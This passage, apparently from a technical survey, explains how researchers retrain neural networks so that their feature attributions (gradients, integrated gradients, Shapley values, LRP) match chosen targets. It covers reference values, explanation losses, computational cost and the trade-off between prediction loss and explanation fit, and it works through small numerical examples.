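# Retraining neural networks so that their explanations match a chosen target

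## Feature attributions, reference values and kinds of target

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input of a predictive model, that divides a single prediction among those inputs. The scores can be shown as a heat map over the pixels of a photograph or as one number per column in a table of measurements. Researchers usually compute attributions after training, without changing the network. In a smaller body of work, they first choose what the attributions should look like, which is the explanation target, and then change the weights of the trained network (the original model) until its attributions come close to that target.

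Some people retrain a classifier to match target explanations because they want it to stop using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task, such as a marker at the edge of a skin photograph. Others are satisfied with the network's predictions but want its attributions to explain something narrower than they do by default, such as why a predicted price differs from the usual one.

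### Attribution, from a linear model to a neural network

In a linear model the idea needs almost no machinery. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and pick a root point x̃, an input at which f is zero. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, rewrite the model as a sum with one term per feature and take each term as that feature's attribution:

Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

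The weight wᵢ is the output's sensitivity to the feature, and the bracketed term is the feature's difference from the baseline. For f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂ − 20, the output at the input (8, 4) is 16. With the root point (5, 2) as the baseline, the attributions are 6 and 10. With the root point (10, 0), they are −4 and 20. Both pairs add up to 16, but even in a model this simple, the choice of baseline changes how much of the output is attributed to each feature.

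Neural networks are not linear, and there are several ways to replace wᵢ. The input gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, needs the least computation, a single backward pass. On its own, it measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, not how much the feature contributed. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that gradients do not in general add up to the output. Gradients also fail where f is locally flat, because a feature can have moved the prediction a long way and still have a gradient near zero.

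In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, and compared the scores of several attribution methods at 500 points. With signs taken into account, the gradient scores were nearly uncorrelated (r between −0.08 and 0.02) with the scores of methods that multiply the gradient by the input or pass the output back through the layers.

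Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x̃ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores, added over all features, equal f(x) − f(x̃), because by the chain rule their sum is the integral of f's rate of change along the line. Software approximates the integral with a few dozen to a few hundred steps. The weakness is that the scores reflect the network's behaviour only on this line, which may pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data.

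The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. Set every feature to its baseline value, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when feature i has its turn. The average of that change over all orders is the feature's attribution. With v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S have their actual values, and d for the number of features, the formula is

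Rᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares in a combination of two games are the same combination of the shares in each. The cost is 2ᵈ evaluations of the network. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for most problems at 15 or 20 inputs.

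Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works through the network's own connections. It starts from the output and redistributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. If neuron k holds relevance Rₖ, a neuron j in the layer below receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) · Rₖ

where zⱼₖ is j's contribution to k, in the simplest rule its activation times the connecting weight. A common variant, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive connections, which makes the scores less noisy and brings them closer to Shapley values. One forward and one backward pass are enough, so LRP is practical for networks with thousands of inputs. It also has a property that matters a good deal for retraining. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on the function that the network computes, whereas LRP scores depend on the weights that compute it. Two networks with identical outputs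 can have different LRP scores.

Unlike raw gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP (only if bias terms receive no share) satisfy conservation, meaning that the attributions for one example add up to the quantity being explained. This property is also called completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. In regression, conservation also gives the attributions the same unit as the output, so if the network predicts an amount in dollars, each feature's attribution is in dollars too.

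### The reference value is an output level

Conservation fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second feature differs between the baseline and the point. The function is 0 at both baselines, so the attributions sum to 1 in both cases.

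These two baselines give the same output, called the reference value and written ỹ. The attributions explain the difference between the model's output and ỹ, so they sum to f(x) − ỹ. *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses the same quantity in its definition of additive attributions. According to the paper, ỹ is usually the model's average output or its output for a neutral input, such as an empty string in sentiment analysis.

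A reference value ỹ is the output level that a prediction is compared with, not a score that somebody wants a feature to have. A seller who sets ỹ = 1000 wants to know what lifted the price above 1000, and does not want any attribution to equal 1000. A reference value is also different from a baseline input x̃, although the literature is inconsistent about the term. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) uses "reference value" for x̃. Every baseline input has an output level, but many inputs share the same level, so ỹ does not determine x̃.

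In classification, users seldom have to choose the reference value ỹ, because the decision boundary, such as the one between "cat" and "not a cat", is a natural zero. A predicted energy or price has no such boundary. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) give the example of a user who might ask why an output is above 0 or why it is above 50. These are different questions about the same prediction, and only the user can decide which one matters.

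### A worked example with two bidders

Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the effect of ỹ with an auction in which the item sells for the highest bid. Bidder 1 offers 1100 and bidder 2 offers 900, so the price is max(1100, 900) = 1100. An absent bidder counts as a bid of zero. The Shapley values follow from the price under each combination of bidders:

| Bidders present | Price | Price above 1000, clipped at zero |
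|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Bidder 1 only | 1100 | 100 |
| Bidder 2 only | 900 | 0 |
| Both | 1100 | 100 |

The first calculation counts the price from zero. If bidder 1 arrives first, bidder 1 adds 1100 and bidder 2 adds nothing. If bidder 2 arrives first, bidder 2 adds 900 and bidder 1 adds the remaining 200. Averaged over the two orders, bidder 1 gets 650 and bidder 2 gets 450. This is reasonable, since either bidder alone would have raised the price far above zero.

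Now suppose the seller will not sell the item for less than 1000 and wants to explain the gain over that base price, as in the right-hand column. Bidder 1 adds 100 in either order, and bidder 2 adds nothing because they were never willing to pay the base price, so the Shapley values are 100 and 0.

The clipping is essential because subtracting 1000 from the price changes none of the differences between rows. The Shapley values of the unclipped f(x) − 1000 are therefore still 650 and 450, and they now add up to the increase from −1000 to 100. The clipped function g⁺(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ) moves the starting point back to zero. It can be used only when ỹ lies between 0 and f(x).

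Another option is to keep the price as it is and choose new baseline bids whose maximum is 1000, but many pairs of bids meet that condition, and they give different attributions. Baseline bids of 1000 and 900 give attributions of 100 and 0, while baseline bids of 0 and 1000 give 150 and −50. Letzgus and colleagues use clipping for their own Shapley calculations because they think it distorts the explanation least, though they acknowledge that it can cause slight distortion.

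All of these pairs add up to 100, but an untrustworthy pair can too. Dividing 650 and 450 by eleven gives about 59 and 41, which satisfy conservation because they sum to 100, yet the 41 goes to a bidder who had no part in the gain. As Letzgus and colleagues warn, any attribution method can pass the conservation test after this kind of rescaling.

The attribution also depends on the method. Integrated gradients gives bidder 2 zero attribution even when the reference bids are both zero, because bidder 1 bids more all along the line from (0, 0) to (1100, 900).

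Training a classifier for "price above 1000" and explaining it would not help, because many functions cross 1000 at the same point as the price P and so give the same decisions. Two examples are P²/1000 and tanh(P − 1000) + 1000. At a price of 1100, the seller's actual gain is 100, but these functions exceed 1000 by 210 and about 1, respectively. The classifier's attributions would therefore have the wrong size.

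### Three kinds of explanation target

Explanation targets differ in how much of the attribution they specify. The most detailed kind gives a value for each feature, or for each of a chosen few. Liu and Avci (*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, 2019) worked on a toxic-comment classifier that gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915, with most of the attribution on the last word. They set a target attribution of 0 for each word on a list of identity words and penalised the squared distance from that target. In a separate experiment with little training data, they set a target of 1 for words known to be toxic. Words outside the lists had no target.

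The target of 1 is hard to reconcile with conservation. Because the classifier's output is a probability, the attributions in one comment can sum to at most 1. If two toxic words each had an attribution of 1, the attributions of all the other words would have to sum to −1 or less. A target like this is better understood as a way to push attributions in one direction than as a value that training could reach in every comment.

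When the features are pixels or points on a surface, the values form a map. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained a network to locate the tip of a crack in metal from measured displacements of the surface. Their target map is the mechanical stress around the tip, which they calculate from a standard equation of fracture mechanics. They compare only the shapes of the network's heat map and the stress field, so the overall size of the scores does not matter.

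A region is a looser target that marks where attribution may or may not fall but does not specify how it is distributed within the permitted area. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) mark forbidden regions with a binary mask, which picks out the inputs that should be irrelevant for each example, and push the gradients there towards zero during training. They also considered enlarging the gradients at relevant inputs, but rejected this because those gradients should be small for examples far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows beforehand how large they should be elsewhere.

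Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, mark the regions where attribution is allowed, using boxes or masks around an object in a photograph or around the button that a software agent should click. They penalize only attribution outside these regions. They treat the regions as weak and possibly incomplete guidance, since a box may leave out legitimate evidence.

Whether an annotation serves as a region or a map depends on how training uses it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, use the same object masks in both ways. One training objective penalises attribution outside the object, which makes the mask a region. Another matches the attribution map to the mask, which makes the mask a map with a uniform value over the whole object. A value target of exactly 0 for some features, like Liu and Avci's for identity words, is in practice a forbidden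 region.

A reference value, ỹ, is the least detailed kind of target. It fixes the sum of the attributions at f(x) − ỹ, but not the attribution of any single feature. The network learns to output f(x) − ỹ instead of f(x), and the chosen method then computes the attributions. Because the researcher doesn't draw a heat map for the network to match, it is hard to build a favourable result into the target. Success also has to be judged by some other measure, because a sum of 100 can be split between two features as 100 and 0, 150 and −50, or 59 and 41.

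### Output band and loss tolerance

Retraining can change a network's predictions as well as its explanations, so it needs a rule for which changes in output are acceptable. Two quite different rules are both called "tolerance".

The output band, from τ− to τ+, determines which outputs the retrained network has to reproduce. Letzgus and colleagues count a training example in the loss only if τ− ≤ f(x) − ỹ ≤ τ+, where f(x) is the original model's output and ỹ is the reference value. Suppose the base price in the auction is 1000 and the band runs from −200 to 200. The loss then includes an auction that the original model prices at 1150 but excludes one that it prices at 300, for which the retrained network can output anything without penalty. In their own tests, with training targets scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they set τ− to −0.3 and τ+ to infinity.

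The loss tolerance, ε, is the amount by which a model's loss may exceed a reference loss. It usually appears in the definition of the Rashomon set, the collection of all models in a class that perform almost as well as the best one. In the notation of *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), a model f belongs to the set if L(f) ≤ L* + ε, where L is the loss on the data and L* is the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves. At ε = 0 only the models with the minimum loss remain, and a larger ε can only add models. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1 to 3 per cent as a typical drop in accuracy. The set is relevant to retraining because its members can depend on different input features while predicting about equally well. Work that starts from an existing network often measures ε from the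 original model's loss instead of L*.

A network can satisfy one rule and break the other. A retrained network that is exact for every auction between 800 and 1200 but returns nonsense at 300 satisfies the band, though its average loss over all auctions may be far above any sensible ε. A network that misprices every auction by 5 may be well within the loss tolerance without reproducing any output exactly. Training makes errors inside the band as small as it can, but the band sets no limit on their size, and ε does not restrict where errors fall.

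### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. The two have little to do with each other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. In work on retraining, plausibility usually means agreement with what people expect the explanation to show, such as overlap with a hand-drawn outline.

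Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks to recognise items of clothing in pictures where the colour of a small square in the top left corner often revealed the correct label. If a network's output depends only on the square, a heat map that covers the shirt is plausible, because people expect a shirt detector to use the shirt, but it is unfaithful. A faithful heat map would be concentrated on the square, which most people would find implausible.

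Explanation fit is the closeness of the attributions to their target after training. If people drew the target, a better fit means greater plausibility by construction, but it does not establish whether the output has stopped depending on the square. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the square and recording what happens to the prediction. Several such tests exist, and they can give different results.

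*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness can only be assessed against a definite claim about the model. For attributions, the reference value is part of that claim. The scores 650 and 450 correctly explain why the auction price is 1100 rather than 0, and the scores 100 and 0 correctly explain why it is 1100 rather than 1000. Swapping the reference values, 0 and 1000, would make both explanations wrong, even though the auction and its outcome would be the same.

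## How an explanation target enters the training loss

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its prediction loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. To make the attributions match a target as well, researchers add a second number, the explanation loss. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the objective as a weighted sum, which in simplified notation is

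minimise L(f(x), y) + λ · D(a(x), t)

Here L is the prediction loss, y the desired output, a(x) the attributions, t their target and D the distance between a(x) and t. The desired output can be a label from the data or, if the aim is to preserve the original model's behaviour, that model's own output. The weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the prediction loss. At λ = 10, a one-unit drop in explanation loss offsets a ten-unit rise in prediction loss.

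Targets that consist of values, maps or regions require an explanation loss as a second term, and this term makes training harder. A reference value only changes the output that the network learns, so it needs no explanation loss.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a forward pass, which computes the output. The attribution method then scores each input feature. If the scores are input gradients, scoring requires a backward pass from the output to the input. The software compares the scores with the target to compute an explanation loss, adds it to the prediction loss, and uses the total to calculate how to change each weight.

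The last part is unusual because the attributions themselves depend on the weights. By the chain rule, the derivative of the explanation loss with respect to a weight θ is

∂D/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂D/∂aᵢ) · (∂aᵢ/∂θ)

If aᵢ is the input gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, then ∂aᵢ/∂θ is the second derivative ∂²f/∂θ∂xᵢ, which measures how the network's sensitivity to feature i changes with the weight θ. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this procedure in 1992 as double backpropagation, to help networks generalise.

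A model with two features and one hidden unit is small enough to work by hand:

f(x) = v · max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Let the starting weights be v = 1, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and b = 0. For the training example (1, 1) the correct output is 3, which is what the model gives, so the squared prediction error is 0. Suppose that feature 2 is a shortcut and that the target for its input gradient is 0. The input gradients are vw₁ = 1 and vw₂ = 2, so the explanation loss is (vw₂)² = 4. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

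| Weight | Before | Derivative of prediction loss | Derivative of explanation loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 0 | 2vw₂² = 8 | 0.92 |
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w₂ | 2 | 0 | 2v²w₂ = 4 | 1.96 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient for feature 2 falls from 2 to 1.80, and the explanation loss falls from 4 to 3.25. The output also falls, to 2.72, which adds 0.08 to the prediction loss. Feature 1 loses some influence too, although the explanation target doesn't require it, because both features pass through v.

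In the next step the prediction loss is no longer at its minimum, and it pushes w₁ and b up by about 0.005 each. The model has begun to replace feature 2 with feature 1 and a constant. How far this replacement can go depends on the data. If feature 1 carries the same information as feature 2 in every training example, the replacement eventually adds nothing to the prediction loss.

### What the second differentiation costs

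*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) counts how often a training step applies a layer's weights. Without an explanation loss, a network with L layers needs 2L − 1 such operations, L forward and L − 1 backward. A penalty on input gradients needs a complete backward pass to compute the gradients, then two more passes to trace how the weights affected them. In effect, the software backpropagates through a network of twice the depth, formed by the forward and backward passes. With the ordinary gradient of the prediction loss included, the total is 5L − 2 operations. For 16 layers, that is 78 instead of 31, about two and a half times as many.

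If the penalty treats each class output separately, most of the extra passes through the network have to run once per class. Ross and colleagues avoid this by summing the log-probabilities of all classes before differentiating, so one set of passes is enough.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. According to Rieger and colleagues, even the simplest gradient-based penalty more than doubles the memory a batch needs, because the software must store the activations and gradients of every layer. When they applied the input-gradient penalty to a 16-layer image classifier, they had to restrict batches to 16 images.

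Training may also fail to minimise the explanation term. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) penalised changes in integrated gradients between an image and slightly altered copies of it. When training on handwritten digits stopped, the prediction loss was typically about 1, but the size of the attribution change was still between 10 and 20. Training also became very unstable as networks got deeper. They suspect that second derivatives caused the problem, but say the architectures may have been unsuitable. Including a term in the loss does not show that training has minimised it, so explanation fit has to be measured afterwards.

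### ReLU networks and smooth activations

The hidden unit in the two-feature model is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an incoming sum z. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear inside each one, so its input gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the boundary.

This does not stop an explanation loss from working. Inside a region, the input gradient is built from products of weights, like vw₂ in the example, so it responds when the weights change. Biases are a different matter, because they only help to determine where one region ends and the next begins. Etmann shows that if the explained output is linear, such as a regression output or a class score before the softmax, then the explanation loss has a derivative of zero with respect to every bias. In the two-feature model, lowering b to −3 would switch the unit off and cut the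 explanation loss from 4 to 0. The derivative at b = 0 gives no sign of this. (There is a small compensation: one of the extra passes becomes unnecessary, and the count for 16 layers drops from 78 to 63.)

The explanation loss also jumps as the weights change, which could disrupt gradient descent. Etmann expects little trouble in practice, because averaging the loss over a batch makes the jumps more numerous but smaller than for a single example. The demonstration uses a tiny network fitted to a sine curve, so it doesn't establish what happens in deep networks.

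A smooth activation function removes the jumps. The usual choice is softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

Softplus is almost identical to ReLU for large β and bends gradually for small β. In the two-feature model with softplus at β = 1, the derivative of the explanation loss with respect to the bias b is about 0.34, so gradient descent lowers b. At β = 10 the derivative is practically zero, as with ReLU, because the unit's input is far from the bend.

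*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) keeps the weights fixed and alters an image until its heat map matches a chosen one. ReLU causes more serious trouble here than in retraining. A ReLU network's input gradient is constant around the image, so its derivative with respect to the image is zero and gives the optimiser no direction for changing the image. The paper therefore optimises with softplus, then tests the altered image on the original ReLU network.

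*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives another reason to prefer a small β. The second derivative of softplus is never larger than β/4, so a smaller β puts a tighter limit on how much the explanation can change when the input changes slightly. The drawback is that softplus outputs 0.69/β at z = 0, where ReLU outputs 0, so swapping it into a trained network changes the predictions before retraining begins. Anyone who swaps ReLU back in at the end needs to measure explanation fit again on the final network.

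### From input gradients to expected gradients

The explanation loss that Ross and colleagues used in 2017 penalises input gradients in forbidden regions:

D = Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

The mask Aₙd is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. Ross and colleagues penalise gradients of log-probabilities because this worked best in practice. Not every example needs a mask. On a set of small artificial images, they needed masks for roughly 1,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the data, to make the network switch from one rule to another. Fifty masks were enough if every batch included annotated examples.

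This loss can miss a feature's influence where the output is flat, because the input gradient is close to zero there. With f(x) = tanh(10x₂), the penalty at x₂ = 1 is close to zero, although raising x₂ from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to almost 1. A network can therefore satisfy the target and still depend on the forbidden feature.

Liu and Avci avoid this problem by using integrated gradients in their explanation loss, Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)², where the sum runs over the listed words in a comment. This made training slower. It took 30 minutes instead of 1 with 50 steps along the line from baseline to input, and 6 minutes with 10 steps. Partly because the second derivatives for the word vectors along the line were slow to compute, they also treated those vectors as constants, so the explanation loss never changes the word vectors directly.

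Their final λ for identity words was 10⁶, which is large mostly because of the units. At that setting, an attribution of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss, about as much as giving the correct label a probability of 37 per cent. Values of λ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define attributions and distances in the same way.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, removed most of the cost with a method called expected gradients:

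aᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

The average is over baselines x′ from the training data and positions α between 0 and 1. Each training step uses only one sampled baseline and one sampled position per example. This estimate is very noisy, but the noise averages out over many steps, and every training example serves as a baseline over the course of an epoch.

When the penalty is a squared distance, the noise also causes training to reduce the variance of the scores, because the average square of a noisy score equals the square of its mean plus its variance. With a target of 0, this pushes the network to make the feature unimportant from every baseline and at every position, which is stricter than making its average score zero. The choice of baselines also sets the reference value ỹ. Expected gradients sum to f(x) minus the average output over the training data, so ỹ is that average.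 A user who wants a different ỹ would need baselines whose average output is ỹ.

Erion and colleagues also dropped the requirement that a target consist of values, so nobody has to know beforehand how large any attribution should be. One of their penalties adds up the differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, so smoother heat maps are penalized less. Another makes the attributions of interacting genes more similar. A third uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, to concentrate attribution on a few features. In each case, D is a function of the attributions alone.

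### Attributions from the forward pass

Rieger and colleagues avoid the second differentiation altogether. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the network's class scores g(x) into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

The part β(x) comes from a chosen group of features S, and γ(x) contains everything else. The calculation carries both parts from the input through each layer, so the attribution is ready at the end of the forward pass and ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it. The explanation loss is the absolute difference between β and its target, summed over examples and feature groups.

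This lets researchers freeze the early layers of an existing network and adjust only the last few, without computing gradients for the frozen ones. S can be a group of features, so a target can also apply to a combination of them. In one experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave single pixels a target of zero, which left the network to rely on interactions between pixels.

Rieger and colleagues describe CDEP as often orders of magnitude faster than recent gradient-based methods, and they left expected gradients out of a comparison because it trained too slowly. Erion and colleagues dispute this. They attribute the difference to errors in the reimplementation of their method and report that expected gradients often trains faster than CDEP. Etmann's way of counting operations also suggests a much smaller slowdown than orders of magnitude. With one random draw per example, the explanation loss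 needs four passes at the interpolated input, which brings the total for 16 layers to about 94 operations instead of 31, or three times as many. This does not change the argument about memory, because expected gradients still has to differentiate through a gradient.

More recent work often uses Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map made by weighting each channel of a convolutional layer's activations by its average gradient. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use cross-entropy to compare this map with an object mask. Their objective has four terms: the classification loss, the match with the mask, a penalty on changes in predictions and heat maps when an attacker alters the image, and a term computed on blended images. They report that training takes only 16 per cent longer. Grad-CAM helps limit the increase because its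 gradient is computed only back to the chosen layer. However, the four terms require choosing several weights, whereas Ross and colleagues had one for explanations.

### A curve as the target

All of these losses apply to attributions of single examples. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, set a target for the model as a whole. Partial dependence is the model's average output when one feature, or a small group, has a fixed value:

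PD(xₖ) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xₖ, x₋ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)

To find the partial dependence of concrete strength on age, for example, one sets the age to 7 days in all N rows of the data, leaves the other columns unchanged and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve.

Engineers expect strength to grow with the logarithm of age, so the target curve is φ₀ ln(age) + φ₁. Training alternates between fitting the constants φ₀ and φ₁ and updating the network's weights, so the user specifies only the curve's shape. The objective is (1 − λ) times the prediction error plus λ times the squared distance between the target curve and the curve from the network's explanation. The experiments used λ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In the usual form of the objective, which leaves the prediction error unweighted, these correspond to weights of 1/3, 1 and 3 on the squared distance.

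Partial dependence doesn't use a gradient with respect to the input, so training doesn't require a second differentiation. Most of the computation goes into making predictions. A curve with 256 points and 300 rows of data requires 76,800 predictions, though a random sample of the rows gives an estimate with fewer.

The target can also apply to inputs that the training data do not cover. In one test, Claes and colleagues trained networks only on concrete up to 15 days old and then had them predict the strength of older samples. Networks without a target failed to follow the logarithm beyond 15 days, and so did networks whose target applied only at the ages in the training data. When the target applied at evenly spaced ages across the full range, the errors were close to those of networks trained on all ages. The training sets had between 25 and 100 samples, and outside knowledge is especially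 useful with so little data. A moderately wrong curve still helped, as long as it resembled the true one.

However, partial dependence is an average, so it may be flat when a feature raises the output for half of the examples and lowers it for the other half. A network can match such a curve perfectly while its attributions for individual examples are far from what the user intended.

### The trade-off curve

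For any attribution method, λ sets how much prediction loss is acceptable in exchange for a closer match to the target explanation. Training the same network with many values of λ and plotting each result's prediction loss against its explanation loss traces the trade-off curve.

A linear model shows its typical shape. Let the correct output be x₁ + 2x₂, where the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the average squared error is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 2)². If the target for feature 2 is a gradient of zero, the explanation loss is w₂². The minimum of the weighted sum is at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2/(1 + λ):

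| λ | w₂ | Explanation loss | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduces the explanation loss by three units and increases the prediction loss by one. Raising it from 3 to 9 also increases the prediction loss by one unit, but reduces the explanation loss by only 0.21. Any reduction in w₂ makes the predictions worse because feature 1 is independent of feature 2 and cannot substitute for it.

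The choice of distance determines whether w₂ reaches zero as λ grows. With a squared distance, w₂ keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, because the penalty's gradient shrinks as w₂ approaches the target. With the absolute distance |w₂|, the size of the gradient doesn't depend on how close w₂ is to the target, so w₂ = 2 − λ/2 until λ = 4 and is exactly zero from then on.

### Penalty, constraint and adjusted multiplier

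With a fixed penalty, the researcher picks λ and finds out after training how well the attributions fit. With a hard constraint, the researcher instead sets a cap c on the explanation loss, and training minimizes the prediction loss subject to that cap. In the linear example, a cap of 0.25 gives w₂ = 0.5, the same model as λ = 3. A researcher who knows how large an attribution they can tolerate can choose c directly, but learns the matching λ only after solving the problem.

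A Lagrange multiplier is a λ that training adjusts by itself. After each update of the weights, it changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − c))

where η is a step size. If the explanation loss is above the cap, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. Suppose the linear example starts at λ = 0 with η = 1, and we solve for the best weights after each change. The explanation loss is 4, which is 3.75 above the cap, so λ becomes 3.75. The new explanation loss is 0.18, slightly below the cap, so λ drops to 3.68 and then drifts down towards 3.

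Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should use constraints whenever a requirement must be met. A fixed penalty is the special case where the step size η is 0, and finding a good penalty value can require repeated training. In their example, half of a network's weights had to be zero. Searching for the right penalty took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method needed one. The constrained method still requires choosing η, but that choice affects how well training solves the problem without changing the problem itself.

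They also show that some solutions can't be reached with any fixed penalty. Suppose the prediction loss is cos x and the explanation loss is sin x, with x between 0 and π/2, and the explanation loss is capped at 0.6. The best permitted solution has a prediction loss of 0.8. But the weighted sum cos x + λ sin x always has its minimum at one end of the interval, because the trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin and a fixed penalty finds only points on the curve's convex envelope. For λ below 1, the explanation loss at the minimum is 1, which breaks the constraint. For λ above 1, it is 0, but the prediction loss is the worst possible. An adjusted multiplier did find the solution, but only with an update rule that damps its oscillations. It is hard to know whether the curves of real explanation losses bulge this way anywhere without first solving the constrained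 problem.

The augmented Lagrangian method, a common refinement, adds a term that grows with the violation. *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization* (2023) adapts it to neural networks. In the notation used here, the constraint affects the weights only while λ + μ(D − c) is positive, where μ is a fixed constant, so it has no effect when D is far enough below the cap c.

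The best argument for a soft penalty is that targets can be wrong. Ross and colleagues rejected hard constraints because masks may be imprecise even when people draw them, and a constraint would enforce the mistakes too. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences of this kind. A looser cap on the explanation loss also allows for errors. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) caps the average explanation loss over a sample, so individual examples may miss their targets. Its analysis shows that a tight cap leaves fewer candidate models, which reduces the number of labelled examples needed to pick a good one, but a cap that is too tight may leave no accurate model.

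A network that meets the cap on its training data can still exceed it on new data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average explanation loss on new examples is at most

c + 2R + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k)

where k is the number of examples with explanation targets and R measures how flexible the class of models is. For a loss between 0 and 1, 1,000 examples and a confidence of 95 per cent, the last term alone is about 0.05. For a large network R may be far bigger, so the guarantee is weak, and a separate test set is the only practical check. In their experiments, a method that alternates between fitting the labels and moving the network towards the set of models that meet the cap satisfied the constraints more often than an augmented Lagrangian did.

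### Choosing a point on the curve

The right point depends on why somebody is retraining the network. If a feature must have almost no influence, as with a protected attribute, it is sensible to cap the explanation loss and accept the resulting prediction loss. If the original predictions must be preserved, the loss tolerance ε comes first, and the best point is the one with the lowest explanation loss within that tolerance. Erion and colleagues used a similar rule for images, choosing the λ with the smallest explanation loss among networks whose test accuracy was within 10 per cent of the baseline. They repeated the analysis with a limit of 1 per cent. The 10 per cent limit is generous, since it let accuracy on one dataset fall from 93 to 85 per cent. Applying such a rule to validation data is also better, because the test set is then not used to choose the network.

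Claes and colleagues chose the λ with the lowest prediction error on validation data, and Liu and Avci used a similar score. This is reasonable when the target contains knowledge that ought to improve the predictions. It can fail badly when the purpose is to remove a shortcut, because validation data from the same source as the training data usually contain the shortcut too. A network that uses the shortcut then scores better than one that does not, so this method tends to select a λ close to zero.

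Ross and colleagues recommend ignoring validation accuracy in that situation and raising λ until the two terms of the objective are about equal in size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ left the network guessing. The rule is based on small networks and a handful of datasets, and the theory doesn't imply that equal terms are best. A few hundred labelled examples without the shortcut, if available, are a better guide, because prediction loss on them measures what the retraining is supposed to improve.

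## Theory: how far explanations can move when outputs may not

Retraining can meet an explanation target without losing accuracy only if other weights give nearly the same outputs with different attributions. Redundant features guarantee that such weights exist. Suppose two thermometers always record the same temperature, so that x₁ = x₂ in every training example. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ then give the same outputs on all of the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

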